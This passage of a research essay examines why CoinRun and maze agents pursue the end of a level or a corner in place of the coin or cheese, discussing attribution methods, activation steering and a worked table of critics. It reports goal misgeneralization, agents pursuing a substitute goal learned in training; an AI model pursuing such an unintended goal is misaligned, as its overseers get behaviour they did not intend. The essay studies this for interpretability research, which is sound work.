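CoinRun has two versions. Hilton and colleagues trained their model on the original, but the altered levels came from a later version that lacks the velocity squares in the corner. The model therefore faced two changes at once, a moved coin and missing velocity information. The missing squares could matter for the coin in particular, because the coin feature also responded strongly to the horizontal velocity square when the character was running right at full speed. Hilton suggested an ablation with the published models for both versions.

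Another problem is that the team used the altered levels both to choose the directions and to compute the scores. The factorisation keeps only the directions with the most attribution. If the coin's score had only shrunk, its direction might have dropped out of the selection, and the coin would seem to have no score. Keeping the directions from ordinary levels and using the altered levels only to compute scores would avoid this.

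Even a genuine fall in the coin's score could have two causes, because the score is a channel's activity multiplied by an average gradient. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, which lowers the activity, or the later layers might make less use of that response, which lowers the gradient. For example, if the activity is 4 and the gradient is 0.5, the score falls from 2 to 0.5 if either the activity drops to 1 or the gradient drops to 0.125. Hilton expected a mixture of both and suggested measuring them separately.

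The image patches can also mislead because they show only the strongest responses. A feature that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples. One feature in the original study had buzzsaws in every example, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

These objections make it much less certain that the coin's attribution disappeared, but they don't affect the finding that the agents ran past the coin.

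### Why a positive score did not mean pursuit

The attributions in the original study mostly explained the critic's value, but the policy chooses the actions. The two clearly differed in Langosco and colleagues' agents. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, so a policy that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. The actor had instead learned to move right. But this difference cannot be the full explanation, because the critic in these agents did not value the coin either.

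The coin detector may also have depended on what was next to the coin. In the original study, the value once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved, yellow-brown background shape for a coin. The shape happened to be next to a wall, as coins always were in training. The coin's position on the screen may have mattered too. The character is always in the centre of the observation, and in training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so it never appeared in the left half. A moved coin does appear there just after the agent runs past it. As with the Breakout tunnels, the fully connected layers may respond differently to an object in a new place, and training never tuned their weights for a coin on the left.

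Both possibilities come from the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and a substitute require different behaviour. Every ordinary CoinRun level is non-distinguishing, because running to the end always collects the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

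Hilton and colleagues had made a related proposal that interpretable features tend to arise only where the training data are diverse. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how often the features made sense. The average rose from 20% for the smallest set to 84% for the largest. The judges could partly guess the number of levels, and they were judging only whether the features were plausible. But if the idea is right, it also explains the trouble with the coin, because the platforms and hazards varied between levels while the coin was always at the end.

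### Evidence from other agents

A maze agent by Langosco and colleagues is a more closely studied example of a network that detects its target but often ignores it. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the agent on about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, each with a junction where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in about 71% of them. Three distances, including that from the junction to the cheese, were enough to predict the choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to nearby cheese, even after controlling for the number of steps.

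About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels that responded at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activity of these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the most likely action at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels thus influence behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. This test keeps each channel's activity realistic, but its combination with activity in the rest of the network may still be new.

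They could also steer the agent to many places by raising one activation out of 32,768. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than editing all 11 channels, so those channels must be only some of the pathways that carry information about the cheese. The CoinRun network likewise had more pathways for buzzsaws than the researchers found.

Judging from this agent, it seems that the coin can receive a positive score even when the agent runs past it. A network can contain a working coin detector that affects its actions in some situations, while another tendency, such as heading for a corner, prevails in others.

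Objects have channels of their own in some networks but not in others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found, as Hilton and colleagues had, that individual channels already carried the interpretable features. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activity into simpler parts, did slightly worse than the channels. But *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that in a maze agent that collects keys in a fixed order, the same channels responded to every key and to the final gem, at different strengths. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, modelled on the CoinRun one. The agent normally took the blue key first in 93% of trials, but adding a constant to all activity in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94%. A factorisation that looks for one group of channels per object would probably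 fail on such a network. The study also notes that large shifts in activity are off-distribution, so successful steering need not reveal how the agent normally picks a target.

Other studies rely more on maps. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used saliency maps to visualise a maze agent's bias towards the top right corner. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares maps for five kinds of agent on CoinRun and describes a deep Q-network's maps as narrower and more static than those of agents rewarded for curiosity. The breadth of a map doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, so the comparison would be more informative if the coin's position varied.

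Changing the scene also exposed a confusion in VPT, a much larger agent that plays Minecraft. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under tree leaves and made the villager stand still. The agent attacked the villager as if chopping down a tree.

### What scores on training levels can predict

Extending Hilton and colleagues' example of the coin and the wall shows how much a correct attribution leaves undetermined. Let $c$ be 1 if the coin is in view and 0 otherwise, and define $w$ the same way for the end wall. In training, $c$ and $w$ are always equal. The table shows four critics that make identical predictions in training, adding 2 percentage points when both the coin and the wall are in view. The scores are exact integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros.

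| Critic | Coin's score in training | Wall's score in training | Points added for a coin alone | Points added for a wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c + w$ | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| $3c - w$ | +3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| $2w$ | 0 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| $2cw$ | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions show differences between the critics that their predictions in training do not. A researcher who knew that the critic was a weighted sum, as the first three are, could use the scores to predict correctly how it would react to a coin in the middle of a level. But $c + w$ and $2cw$ have the same scores, even though $c + w$ reacts to a coin alone and $2cw$ reacts only when the wall is there too. The scores match without any error in the attribution, because the path from the baseline introduces the coin and the wall together and never passes through a screen with only one of them.

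The critic that Langosco and colleagues measured looks most like $2w$, since its value was high at the end of the level with or without a coin. Hilton and colleagues' critic gave the coin a positive score, so it may work differently. Repeating the test with and without coins on that network would help show how. Either way, the result would describe the critic's prediction of reward. Predicting where the agent runs would require attributions for its action probabilities, which would leave the same ambiguity about combinations.

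A correct attribution on training levels can therefore suggest which changes to try. A high score for the end wall is a good reason to move the coin away from it. But the score cannot replace the experiment, and it gives no information about objects that were absent from training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that behaviour towards such objects can still be predictable. They trained PPO agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects, including shapes and colours they had never seen. Assigning each object a single number was enough to predict, in 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. The preferences also depended on earlier training. Agents that learned a second target still valued features of the first, even when those features were irrelevant to the new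 task.

Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse in a maze agent. It was trained to reach a yellow line, and it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. General rules about which features guide agents' choices may not hold across set-ups.

If a policy is small enough, people can read its rule for every state instead of scoring inputs one state at a time. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision tree to cross a grid with lava, where the goal was always in the top right corner. It was clear from the tree that the policy would not adapt to a new layout, and it did get stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new tree trained on random layouts solved them and was still readable. Nobody can read a convolutional network like CoinRun's this way, so moving the coin remains the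 more direct test.
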